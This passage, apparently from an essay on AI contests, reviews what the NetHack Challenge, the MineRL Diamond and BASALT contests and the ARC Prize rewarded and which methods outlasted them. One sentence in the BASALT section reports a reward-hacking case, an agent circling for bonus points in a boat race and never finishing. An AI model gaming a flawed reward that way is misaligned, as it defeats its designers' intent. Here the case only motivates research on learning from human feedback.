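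The Decathlon also gave earlier evidence of transfer. Its results already gave some reason to think that nnU-Net would work on new organs, whereas the speed records gave very little reason to think that Muon would work on large models, and nobody knew until companies paid to test it. Entrants in the speed race left out ordinary weight decay because it did more harm than good in the small model, but when Moonshot trained larger models without it, some of the weights grew too large. Scoring entries on two or three sizes of model might have revealed the problem earlier.

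## What did the NetHack Challenge reward, and what outlasted it?

The 2021 NetHack Challenge rewarded high typical scores in the computer game NetHack, but scoring well turned out to be quite different from making progress towards winning the game. The winning program, AutoAscend, followed handwritten rules, most of which are useless outside NetHack. Researchers later trained neural networks on recordings of its play. AutoAscend's overall design also resembles the software that helps language models play NetHack today, although the main ideas are older than the contest.

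### The game and the contest

NetHack dates from 1987 and draws its dungeon with letters and symbols on a text screen. The player's character has one of 13 roles, such as Valkyrie or Tourist. To win, the character must descend through about 50 levels, find an amulet, carry it back to the surface and offer it to a god. The game generates a new dungeon each time and contains hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects. When the character dies, the player has to start over. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

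*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that 483 entrants registered and made 631 submissions over 144 days. Agents could use the full keyboard, with 113 possible actions. The organisers rotated the character's role, race, alignment and gender so that an entry couldn't specialise in one easy character. Separate prizes for neural and symbolic entries encouraged a direct comparison between the two. Symbolic bots follow rules written by people, while most neural entries used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a reward.

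The final evaluation ran each submission on 4,096 games. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins, then median score, then mean score. No entry came close to winning a game, so the median decided the ranking.

Symbolic bots took the top three places. AutoAscend's median score was about 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best neural entry. But 5,300 is only just above a beginner's score, and human games that end in a win average about 7 million points. AutoAscend did much better with easy roles such as the Valkyrie. About one in 20 of its Valkyries scored over 30,000, and about as many reached the tenth level of the dungeon.

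RAPH was itself a hybrid. Hand-written rules handled exploring, eating and managing equipment, and a neural network took over when a monster came into view. The network chose between moving or attacking in eight directions, shooting in eight directions, and three scripted actions such as praying. Its developers trained it only on the parts of the game with a hostile monster in view, so it didn't have to learn anything else. (Some entrants in the MineRL contests, set in the game Minecraft, also scripted part of the play.)

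Hambro and colleagues credit neural agents with a nearly fivefold improvement over the median score of their 2020 baseline. That figure probably refers to RAPH, in which case some of the improvement came from its hand-written rules.

### How AutoAscend works

AutoAscend repeats four steps throughout the game:

1. Read the screen and update a record of the game. The record includes the map of every level visited, the objects seen there, nearby monsters, and the contents of the character's bags.
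2. Choose a strategy that suits the situation, such as exploring the level, fighting, or healing in an emergency.
3. Turn the strategy into key presses. To throw a dagger, for example, the program presses "t", then the letter for the dagger, then a direction.
4. Check whether something more urgent has come up. If a monster appears, fighting interrupts exploring, and if the character is badly hurt, healing interrupts fighting.

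In a fight, AutoAscend chooses among 34 actions. Thirty-two of them are moving, striking, shooting or firing a wand in one of eight directions. The other two are waiting and writing "Elbereth" on the floor, a word that scares away many monsters. A formula scores each action, and the program takes the highest-scoring one. The developers used NetHack's source code and the players' wiki to calculate damage. The program also avoids shooting when a pet is in the way, and estimates where a wand's ray will go after it bounces off a wall.

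Three rules for eating brought a large improvement, especially for characters that are bad at fighting. The character eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If there are none and it is hungry, it eats the food it carries. As a last resort, it prays when it is fainting from hunger, but waits at least 500 turns between prayers.

Most of the detail in these routines is knowledge of NetHack, but the design underneath could serve in other games:

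| Part of AutoAscend | Knowledge of NetHack | Reusable structure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Shop prices help to identify an object | Keep a record of things no longer on the screen |
| Strategies | How to solve the boulder puzzles | Let urgent tasks interrupt less urgent ones |
| Fighting | Never strike a floating eye | Score every possible action and take the best |
| Controls | Which keys throw a dagger | Combine several key presses into one command |
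| Eating | Which corpses are safe, and when to pray | Try cheap options before costly ones |

Little in the reusable column was new in 2021. AutoAscend's developers describe their system for choosing strategies as a variation on a behaviour tree, a standard tool in game programming. RAPH's developers compare their design to the options framework, a 1999 method for building an agent out of skills that each run for many steps. As with boosted trees on Kaggle, the contest showed that a known approach worked on a hard problem. It didn't show how much that approach contributed, because the organisers never compared AutoAscend with a version that had the same knowledge of NetHack but a different structure.

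### How the scoring rule shaped play

An entry can't raise its median score by improving a game that is already above the median. If the median is 1,800 points, for example, continuing a game from 3,000 points to 30,000 leaves it unchanged. Continuing also takes time, and in the development phase entries had only two hours to play 512 games. Some entries therefore quit games once they had enough points. Hambro and colleagues see signs of this in RAPH and the second-placed symbolic bot, which quit 46% and 44% of their games. AutoAscend quit 34% of its games, though they don't name it as an example of early stopping.

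The rule also made weak characters more important than strong ones, because a team could raise its median by turning poor games into average ones. Kakao Brain's team, which came second in the neural track, trained separate networks for five roles, including Healer, Tourist and Wizard. Other entries protected weak characters by keeping them near the surface, where the monsters are less dangerous. RAPH and the third-placed neural entry seem to have stayed on the first level on purpose. Staying near the surface helped the score but made winning impossible. It probably also contributed to the many deaths from hunger, since a character that doesn't explore soon runs out of food.

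These tactics are task-specific engineering, and they don't help with the task the organisers cared about. Ranking entries first by wins had no effect because no entry had any. Hambro and colleagues conclude that future contests need a metric closer to real progress, perhaps one that rewards particular achievements along the way.

### Training neural networks on AutoAscend's play

The bot AutoAscend became a source of training data soon after the contest. The NetHack Learning Dataset includes about 110,000 of its games, with every key press recorded. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, made a similar dataset of more than 3 billion steps, each labelled with the strategy AutoAscend was following. They then used imitation learning to train a system to copy the bot's recorded play.

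Their baseline used an LSTM, a network that processes a game one step at a time and carries a summary forward. They tried adding a transformer, and they tried using the strategy labels, so that one part of the network chose a strategy and another chose the key. They also tested reinforcement learning on top of imitation. The table shows the median scores:

| Network | Imitation only | Imitation and reinforcement learning |
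|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 403 | 779 |
| LSTM with strategy labels | 614 | 972 |
| LSTM and transformer | 914 | 887 |
| LSTM and transformer with strategy labels | 731 | 894 |
| *AutoAscend, for comparison* | *4,918* | *4,918* |

The best network trained only on recordings (the "offline" setting) improved on the baseline by 127%, and the best network trained with reinforcement learning (the "online" setting) improved on it by 25%. AutoAscend's median score was still about five times that of the best network.

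The labels offer a partial test of whether AutoAscend's structure is useful in itself. They raised the plain LSTM's median score by about half, while enlarging the part of the network that chooses actions brought no such gain on its own. But the labels lowered the transformer version's score in the offline setting and barely changed it in the online one. Piterbarg and colleagues suggest that the structure helps a network that cannot fit the data well but hurts one that already fits it too closely.

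More data didn't close the gap either. When Piterbarg and colleagues increased the number of training games from 10 to 100,000, each tenfold increase helped less than the one before, and the mean score levelled off at around 1,000, compared with about 8,500 for AutoAscend. A network with 99 million parameters also did worse than one with 51 million. These networks are tiny by the standards of language models, and each trained for only 48 hours on a single graphics processor. The results therefore don't rule out gains from much larger runs, though even a perfect copy of AutoAscend would be far from winning NetHack.

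Piterbarg and colleagues describe the gap between symbolic and neural agents in the contest as more than fourfold, while Hambro and colleagues call it nearly threefold. The two papers probably compared AutoAscend with different entries. Hambro and colleagues used RAPH. Piterbarg and colleagues excluded RAPH and the Kakao Brain entry because both relied on hand-engineering, and used the third-placed neural entry, Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, as their baseline. That entry learned entirely from data and is unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-5. A third of AutoAscend's score of 5,300 is about 1,770 and a quarter is about 1,325, so a fairly small difference between the neural entries would explain both figures.

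The team behind Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 released its training code during the contest. An agent trained with this code reached a mean score of about 700 after less than a day on one consumer graphics card, compared with about 400 for the organisers' baseline. Piterbarg and colleagues later based their networks on the team's design.

Quarantiello, Marzeddu and colleagues (2023) built *LuckyMera*, a framework for NetHack agents in which each skill is a separate module, either hand-written or learned. The program runs the most important skill that is possible at the moment. They report that a bot built with *LuckyMera* would have placed in the contest's top six. All of this follow-up work was on NetHack, so it is weak evidence that anything in the winning entry would transfer to a different task.

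### Language models on NetHack

Since 2024, researchers have tested language models on NetHack as part of BALROG, a benchmark of six games and simulated environments. Jack Parker-Holder and Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the contest report, also worked on BALROG. According to the research group Epoch AI, BALROG measures progress in NetHack by the highest dungeon level and experience level a model reaches, and averages this over games. It doesn't use the game's own score. BALROG's developers used records of human play to estimate how often players who reached each dungeon or experience level went on to win, and a model gets the higher of its two estimates. Because a very good game raises the average, a model no longer benefits from stopping after a decent one.

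*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare how language models played when they chose single commands, such as a step north, and when they chose from 78 skills written as Python programs, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. Across 14 models, average progress rose from 0.69% with single commands to 1.98% with skills. The average cost of a game fell from $4.35 to $0.59, because the model had fewer decisions to make. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, reached the fourth level in 84% of games with skills and in 3% without them.

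Reinforcement learning widened the gap. Afterwards, a small model called Qwen-3.5-4B reached level 5.5 on average with skills but only 1.5 with single commands. Piterbarg and colleagues found that AutoAscend reached level 3.1 on average. Qwen's higher level doesn't make it the better player, because it always played a Valkyrie, while AutoAscend had to play every role and scored far more points. Cupiał and colleagues also stopped games after 5,000 steps, while AutoAscend's typically last more than 27,000.

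Much stronger models have since appeared, and on September 21, 2026, one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed NetHack. It won on its third attempt, playing a dwarven Valkyrie, after 37,140 turns. Kenny (2026), the blogger who set up the attempts and wrote *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this was the first win by a language-model agent. Astra wrote its own harness, the software that feeds a model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The harness used helper programs for tedious work and kept the model's memory in files. Astra could also consult NetHack's source code.

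Astra won one of three games with an easy role. A single win would have put it ahead of every entry in 2021, but those entries had to play thousands of games with changing roles, on a machine with four processor cores and one graphics card. Astra's result doesn't show how often it would win under those rules.

In November 2026 the software-testing company Antithesis reported a more reliable way to beat NetHack. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) say in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that its system finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of randomly generated games. They describe earlier wins by bots and AI models, including Astra's, as narrow because they depended on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly roles. However, the system searches through possible games for a path that wins, which is a different problem from playing a single game in which every mistake is permanent.

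### Do the newer agents use ideas from the contest?

The skills that Cupiał and colleagues wrote work much like AutoAscend's strategies. The software keeps a map of earlier levels and a list of the character's possessions, and it interrupts a skill if the character is hurt or a new enemy appears. The main difference is that a language model chooses the next skill, rather than a set of fixed rules.

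This similarity is weak evidence that the contest influenced them. Cupiał and colleagues say they drew on human knowledge of NetHack and, like RAPH's developers, trace their approach to the options framework. Some of them had worked on NetHack before and very probably knew of AutoAscend, but they could have arrived at this design without it. The origin of Astra's harness is even less certain. AutoAscend's code is public, so Astra may have encountered it in training, but it could also have decided independently to put routine tasks in helper programs.

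Language models also need less hand-written knowledge of the game. AutoAscend's developers wrote a rule telling a character stuck in a sealed vault to drop the gold and follow the guard out. The library that Cupiał and colleagues built had no skill for dropping gold. When GPT-5 got stuck in a vault, it tried several skills without success. It then switched to single commands to drop the gold and walk out along the guard's corridor, and afterward went back to the exploring skill.

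## Did the MineRL contests in Minecraft produce general learning methods?

The MineRL contests produced some fairly general methods, but there is little evidence that any were useful outside Minecraft. In MineRL Diamond (2019–2021), strict rules kept most task-specific engineering out of the main contest, and none of its entries found a diamond. In MineRL BASALT (2021 and 2022), entrants could use any method, and the winners scripted much of their agents' behavior. The largest advances in Minecraft came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose researchers used the contests' software or task but not the winning methods.

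### The rules of MineRL Diamond

Minecraft is a video game set in a world of blocks, which players dig up and turn into tools and buildings. To get a diamond, an agent has to chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe, dig stone with it, make a stone pickaxe, dig and smelt iron ore, make an iron pickaxe, and find a diamond underground. The score is the sum of rewards for 12 items, including 1 point for a log, 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond. An agent that got every item would score 1,571, or 547 without the diamond.

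Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019), in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, wanted to reduce the amount of practice that reinforcement learning needs. They gave entrants more than 60 million recorded steps of human play, so that agents could learn partly by imitation. The organisers also tried to stop teams from tailoring their agents to Minecraft, using four kinds of rule:

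1. Limits on practice and computing. An agent could train for at most 8 million steps in the game, about 110 hours of play, and for four to six days on modest hardware.
2. Retraining. In the final round, teams submitted their training code, and the organisers ran it from scratch in an altered version of the game, with new textures for example.
3. A ban on hand-coded knowledge. In 2020, for instance, a team could reward its agent for curiosity but not for finding a particular object. An agent could learn when to switch between skills, but the team could not write the conditions for switching.
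4. Disguised observations and actions, from 2020 onwards.

The organisers added the disguise because teams in the first contest had cut down the set of possible actions. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that all nine top teams did this, for example by removing actions that expert players almost never used. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes how a neural network translated every action, and the list of what the agent was carrying, into 64 numbers between −1 and 1. The agent had to output 64 numbers, which a second network translated back into an action such as crafting a pickaxe. Teams could not tell what the numbers meant. The organisers left the game's images undisguised because they wanted agents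 to learn from them.

### How general were the Diamond entries?

The table shows the best valid entry in each contest:

| Contest | Team | Average score | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CDS | 61.61 | None |
| 2020 | HelloWorld | 39.55 | None |
| 2021, research track | X3 | 76.97 | None |
| 2021, introductory track | WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | In 21 of 100 games |

The original winner in 2020 scored 72.51, but the organisers later disqualified it for breaking the rules. In 2021, the research track kept the strict rules, while the introductory track dropped most of them. An agent that collected everything up to a furnace and a stone pickaxe in every game, and then stopped, would score 99. Even X3's research entry averaged less than that.

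Many teams handled the disguised actions with k-means, a standard method for sorting data into groups. They sorted the actions in the human recordings into about 100 clusters, and their agents chose a cluster instead of 64 separate numbers. This requires no knowledge of what the actions mean, so it should work in any environment with recordings of people acting. Guss and colleagues count the method's wide use as a success of the disguise, but the baselines they gave entrants already used k-means, so the entrants didn't have to discover it.

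The best entries also split the task into stages. HelloWorld trained a separate policy (a rule for choosing actions, in this case a neural network) for each range of total reward, and another to choose between them. X3 also used one policy to switch between others, and added several ways to learn more from the recordings and from the agent's own best games. This structure suits a task that gives rewards in a fixed order. Guss and colleagues acknowledge that entrants' knowledge of Minecraft influenced their choice of such methods, even though their code could not refer to the game. Guss and colleagues suggested training every entry in a second environment as well, but the 2021 contest did not include this.

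For its 2021 entry, SneakySquids took GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on text, and trained it further to predict the actions of Minecraft players. It learned faster and scored higher than similar networks trained from scratch. The entry came third in the research track with a score of only 14.35, and other researchers were already reporting similar benefits from language models.

*The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021), written by the organisers, says that the top 2019 entries advanced hierarchical imitation learning, among other areas. That may be true, but none of the organisers' three reports on the results includes a test of an entry outside Minecraft. Retraining in an altered version of the game shows that a method doesn't depend on particular colours or textures, which is a much weaker kind of generality.

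### The 2021 track that allowed scripts

The introductory track let teams write scripts, train for as long as they liked and see the real actions. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports that teams in this track found the first diamonds in the contest's history.

WinOrGoHome's agent still used reinforcement learning, but the team designed 20 actions for it, blocked some when they would be pointless, and wrote a more detailed reward. X3, which came second, scripted everything except chopping down trees. Its agent found a diamond in about 10% of games.

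This division of labour makes sense because making a wooden pickaxe takes one if-then statement to program, but an agent has trouble learning it when the chance comes up only once a game, after several other steps. Finding a tree and walking up to it is hard to program and easier to learn. A little knowledge of the game added a lot of points, as it did for AutoAscend in NetHack.

Both teams also entered the research track. WinOrGoHome scored 28 times as much in the introductory track as in the research track, and X3 scored nearly six times as much. WinOrGoHome also trained its introductory-track agent on 2.5 billion frames, about 300 times the research track's limit, so hand-coded knowledge doesn't explain the whole difference. Nobody tested how well its general method would have done with that much training and no special actions.

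### BASALT's tasks and judges

MineRL Diamond used a formula to measure success, but for many real tasks nobody can write a good formula, and an agent may exploit a flawed one. For example, an agent meant to win a boat race learned to circle endlessly collecting bonus points and never finished. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed a contest to advance learning from human feedback, where an agent works out what people want from their demonstrations, comparisons or other responses. They saw this as relevant to safety because a sufficiently powerful agent with the wrong objective could cause a catastrophe.

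The contest had four tasks, each with a written description and no reward:

- find a cave
- make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
- build a pen beside a village house and get a pair of animals into it
- build a house in the style of the village without damaging anything

Teams could use any method that didn't extract extra data from the game. The organisers hoped that having to do well on four tasks would discourage hard-coding.

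Judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world, and either picked the better one or called a draw. The organisers turned these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players. TrueSkill keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and of how uncertain that estimate is. After a win, the winner's estimate rises and the loser's falls, and the change is larger if the result was a surprise or the estimates were uncertain. The organisers then put the four tasks on a common scale and averaged them:

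score on a task = (x − μ) ÷ max(σ, 1)

Here x is the agent's rating, μ is the average rating of all entries on that task, and σ is the standard deviation of those ratings. The minimum of 1 stops the score from exaggerating small differences when every agent is about equally bad. Without it, if σ were 0.05, a meaningless lead of 0.1 would count as 2 points.

The evaluation method could separate good entries from bad ones, but not the leaders from each other. In 2021 the top three teams averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. A single rating typically had an uncertainty of about 0.7, so an average over four tasks could be off by up to about 0.35. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) say in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that a second evaluation might well have ranked the top three differently.

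### What the leading BASALT entries learned, and what people scripted

The table lists the components of the top three entries from each year. VPT (Video PreTraining) is an OpenAI model trained on videos to play Minecraft. The organisers gave it to all entrants in 2022.

| Entry | Learned from people | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| KAIROS (1st, 2021) | Walking to a good spot; recognising caves, animals and water | Most other skills, and the rules for switching between them |
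| obsidian (2nd, 2021) | Nearly everything, by imitation | A simplified set of actions, and a threshold for ending the task |
| NotYourRL (3rd, 2021) | Nearly everything, by imitation | A simplified set of actions |
| GoUp (1st, 2022) | Moving around, using VPT; recognising caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops | House building, and the rules for switching between skills |
| UniTeam (2nd, 2022) | Every action, copied from similar moments in the recordings | The rule for when to look for a new match |
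| voggite (3rd, 2022) | Most behaviour, by imitation using VPT | Changes in behaviour after key actions, such as pouring out the water |

The winning entries used much the same design in both years. KAIROS trained a network to recognise scenes from about 82,000 hand-labelled pictures, and a script used the network's output to decide what to do next. When the network classified a scene as a cave with high confidence, for example, the script ended the task. GoUp used labelled pictures in the same way, and built its houses with fixed routines for pillars, walls and doors. Other developers could reuse the general plan of training an agent to see and move, then scripting the rest, but they would have to label new pictures and write new scripts for every task.

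KAIROS won because of the waterfall task, on which it scored 2.81 and no other team scored above 0.21. On the other three tasks it averaged −0.05, while the teams obsidian and NotYourRL averaged 0.74 and 0.69.

The obsidian entry is better evidence of a general method. The team used the same algorithm, IQ-Learn, on all four tasks and changed only details such as the available items, network size and training length. IQ-Learn uses recordings of experts to learn how valuable each action is. Researchers had published it separately that year, so BASALT tested it but probably didn't produce it.

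The team NotYourRL tried hardest to learn from comparisons. It trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of two clips a person would prefer. Because the team ran out of time, it generated the preferences automatically, always ranking human play above the agent's, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time, but training the agent with it did not visibly improve the agent's play, and the team left it out of the final entry. The reward model had probably learned to recognise human play without learning much about what made a good waterfall or pen.

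In the 2022 contest, agents started from VPT and could already move around the Minecraft world. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports average scores of 0.73 for GoUp, 0.13 for UniTeam and 0.06 for voggite. A simple imitation baseline scored −0.32, and two expert human players scored 2.43 and 2.17. GoUp closed about 40% of the gap between the baseline and the human players, and UniTeam about 17%.

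GoUp's score also hides differences in quality. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), an analysis of the judges' detailed answers, found that GoUp made waterfalls almost as reliably as people did. But it was much worse at choosing a good location and taking a good picture, the parts of the task that are hardest to define.

### Did BASALT advance learning from human feedback?

The organisers thought both contests achieved their main research goals, because entrants developed several different methods and the best ones clearly beat the baseline. They counted demonstrations as human feedback, so by their definition most of the leading entries learned from people. But imitation learning was already common, and MineRL Diamond had encouraged it too.

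The contests did less to advance methods that learn from human feedback on an agent's behaviour. In 2021, teams could use up to ten hours of live human feedback when the organisers retrained their agents, but Shah and colleagues report that none of the top teams did. Such methods are hard to develop without a score that shows whether a change helped. The public leaderboard was a poor substitute because it had too few comparisons and its order was completely different from the final ranking.

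The clearest example is KAIROS, a team that won in 2021 with scripts and returned in 2022 with a new method that combined IQ-Learn, VPT and a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of videos. This was just what the organisers wanted, and it won a research prize, but it came ninth with a score of −0.36, slightly below the baseline. The result shows that following the purpose of the contest was a poor way to win, though the method itself may still be good, since combining so many parts in a few months is difficult.

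In their 2022 retrospective, Milani and colleagues say that entrants in such contests can usually rank highly without meaningfully following the organisers' intent. The MineRL Diamond organisers tried to prevent this with strict rules, which took a lot of work to explain and enforce. The BASALT organisers instead allowed everything and gave separate prizes for interesting research. Milani and colleagues suggest adjusting the balance between prizes for ranking and prizes for research, and offering more varied baselines so that entrants can start from the kinds of methods the organisers hope to see.

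The later spread of learning from human comparisons can't be credited to BASALT either. Researchers had already used such comparisons in 2020 to train a language model to write better summaries, as Shah and colleagues noted in their BASALT proposal.

### Video PreTraining

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found a way to learn from ordinary Minecraft videos, which don't show what keys the player pressed:

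1. Hire people to play the game, and record their screens, key presses and mouse movements for about 2,000 hours.
2. Train a network to work out the key presses from the video. It can see what happens before and after each moment, which makes this much easier than deciding what to do next.
3. Use this network to label about 70,000 hours of videos from the internet.
4. Train a second network to imitate the players in those videos.
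5. Train the second network further, first on videos of the early part of the game, and then by reinforcement learning with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

The first network identified about 91% of key presses correctly. The second network learned from those outputs as labels, which is pseudo-labelling, the technique that spread among Kaggle entrants. The finished agent found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal found diamonds in 15% and made the pickaxe in 12%. An agent trained only by reinforcement learning, without the videos, got almost no reward.

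WinOrGoHome's agent had found diamonds about as often, in 21% of 15-minute games. But it could make a tool with a single command, while OpenAI's agent had to drag items around a menu with the mouse. OpenAI's agent also learned skills useful for other tasks. The top three BASALT entries in 2022 all used VPT, which is good evidence that it transfers to new tasks within Minecraft. Baker and colleagues argue that the method could work for other uses of a computer, but they tested it only in this game.

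OpenAI built VPT's training environment partly from the MineRL contests' software, and one of the paper's authors, Brandon Houghton, had helped to create MineRL and organise the contests. The paper also cites contest entrants' work, including a later version of the CDS method, as earlier attempts to find diamonds. But OpenAI collected its own recordings, and its method did not come from a winning entry. The method would also have broken the rules of MineRL Diamond. Its reinforcement learning alone used about 14 billion frames, 1,750 times the limit, and its imitation stage took 720 graphics processors about nine days.

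### DreamerV3

The method closest to what the Diamond organisers wanted also came from outside the contests. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to find diamonds from scratch without human recordings or a hand-made series of easier tasks. It trains three networks at once. The first, called a world model, predicts what will happen after each action. The second estimates how much reward will follow, and the third chooses actions. The last two train on sequences that the world model generates, so the agent can learn more from each step in the real game.

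Reinforcement learning usually needs new settings for each task, partly because the size of the rewards varies so much. DreamerV3 avoids this in several ways. One is to compress large numbers before predicting them:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

This turns 1 into about 0.7 and 1,000 into about 6.9, so the network can handle both without adjustment. DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and robot control, and did better than specialised methods on many of them. These results are much stronger evidence of generality than retraining an agent in Minecraft with new textures.

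DreamerV3 is the third version of an existing algorithm, and it used none of the contests' recordings. The MineRL Diamond contests contributed to it by making finding a diamond a well-known unsolved problem. Hafner and colleagues mention the contests when explaining why they chose Minecraft, but they might have chosen it anyway, since it was already a popular environment for research.

### What lasted from the contests?

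The by-products of the contests have outlasted the winning entries. The MineRL software was used in VPT and remained the basis for BASALT, although it was built on Malmo, an older Minecraft research environment.

After the 2022 contest, the organisers turned BASALT into a permanent benchmark. Milani and colleagues released about 14,000 recordings of people doing the four tasks, containing 26 million pairs of images and actions, and 3,049 of the judges' comparisons between 17 agents, including the two human players. Researchers can compare a new agent with these without repeating all the old judgments, though people still have to judge the new agent. The benchmark's example code trains an agent by imitation on top of VPT, an approach inspired by a successful 2022 entry, so at least one idea from an entry outlasted the contest in a small way.

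Researchers were still using the diamond task in 2025. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the first agent to find diamonds after learning only from existing recordings, with no practice in the game. It used 100 times less data than VPT and had to choose more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions in a row. MineRL entrants had already attempted something similar, although the paper presents the challenge as new. The second-placed team in 2019 trained its agent only on human recordings, and the 2020 contest had a separate track for such agents, none of which found a diamond.

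However, results on the diamond task are hard to compare across years. Milani and colleagues warn in *BEDD* that many researchers who claimed to have solved the task had changed it, for example by simplifying the game or letting the agent see hidden information. In the contests, at least, all entrants in the same track had to follow the same rules.

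## Are the winning entries of the ARC Prize general reasoning methods?

The winning entries of the ARC Prize are systems built for ARC puzzles, but some of their methods also work elsewhere. Test-time training has improved a language model's performance on other kinds of reasoning, and small recursive networks can solve Sudokus and mazes. In the newest version of the contest, a leading team gained more from better general-purpose models than from tools it built by hand.

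### What is an ARC puzzle?

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill each closed shape with the colour of the dot inside it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right.

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first collection of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He argued that a high score on a familiar task may come from practice or built-in knowledge, so a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle therefore has its own rule and needs only knowledge that small children have, such as that objects persist and can be counted. The puzzles that decide the contest are hidden, so a trick that works on only one puzzle should not help.

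People find the puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format, but its rules involve several steps, and a typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games without instructions.

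Hiding the puzzles stops entrants from fitting their programs to particular ones, but entrants can still prepare for puzzles of this type by listing the operations that designers tend to use, or by generating a huge number of similar puzzles and training on those. With enough practice puzzles, the hidden ones are no longer very new. The organisers' report on the latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and gives evidence that it also affects commercial models. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers. When the organisers tested Google's Gemini 3, its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the correct ARC colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours.

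### The winners from 2020 to 2026

| Year | Winner | Test | Score on hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Search over hand-written operations | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% |
| 2024 | The ARChitects | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | NVARC | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | Fields Model | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |
| 2026 | Tufa Labs | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% |

The winner of the first contest, on Kaggle in 2020, wrote a library of operations on grids, such as rotating, cropping and recolouring. The program tried chains of these operations until it found one that reproduced all the example pairs, then applied that chain to the test grid. This kind of search is a general idea, but the library was built specifically for these puzzles. With 100 operations there are a million chains of three and ten billion chains of five, so the program could find only short rules. Entrants mostly used variations on this method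 for the next three years.

The ARC Prize began in 2024, with more than $1 million in prizes. According to ARC Prize (2024), the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's contest. The team that scored 55.5% did not publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, whose entry used test-time training. In 2025, NVARC, a team from Nvidia, built on the ARChitects' entry and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on many synthetic puzzles.

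NVARC's 24% looks like a step back because ARC-AGI-2 is harder than ARC-AGI-1. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, surveyed 82 approaches and found that scores fell by a factor of two to three between the two versions for every type of method. They see this as a fundamental weakness in combining several steps of reasoning. Part of the fall must come from the puzzles being harder, since by the survey's figures an average person solves 77% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 60% of those in ARC-AGI-2. But the drop for people is much smaller, so the entries of the time were probably less general than their ARC-AGI-1 scores suggested.

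The 2026 results came out on December 4. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the threshold for the grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first on ARC-AGI-2, and Tufa Labs, a small research company in Zurich, came first on ARC-AGI-3. Each came second on the other test. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to test-time adaptation, a broader term that includes test-time training. The same two teams led on two such different tests, which is some evidence that their methods are general, although a skilled team can also build a separate system for each test.

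Before these results, Chollet and colleagues had judged that accuracy on the first two versions was limited mainly by engineering, and that solving the puzzles with little computation still needed new ideas. The jump from 24% to 91% in a year is consistent with their view of accuracy. It is harder to tell whether they were right about the need for new ideas. The 2026 winners were accurate and used little computation, running offline within the contest's limits, but the freely available models that entrants could start from had also improved a great deal.

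### How test-time training works

A model's weights normally stay fixed once training is over. In test-time training, the model adjusts its weights for each new puzzle just before answering it. A typical version for ARC works like this:

1. Train a language model on many ARC-style puzzles written out as text.
2. Take a new puzzle with three example pairs. Hide the second grid of one pair and treat that pair as the question, with the other two as examples. Doing this for each pair in turn gives three practice puzzles with known answers.
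3. Make more practice puzzles by rotating or reflecting all the grids and by swapping colours. Three puzzles in eight orientations and ten colour schemes make 240.
4. Train the model briefly on these: θ ← θ − η·∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L is the model's error on the practice puzzles and η is the size of the step.
5. Ask the adjusted model for the real answer several times, using rotated and recoloured versions of the question. Undo the changes and keep the answer that comes up most consistently.
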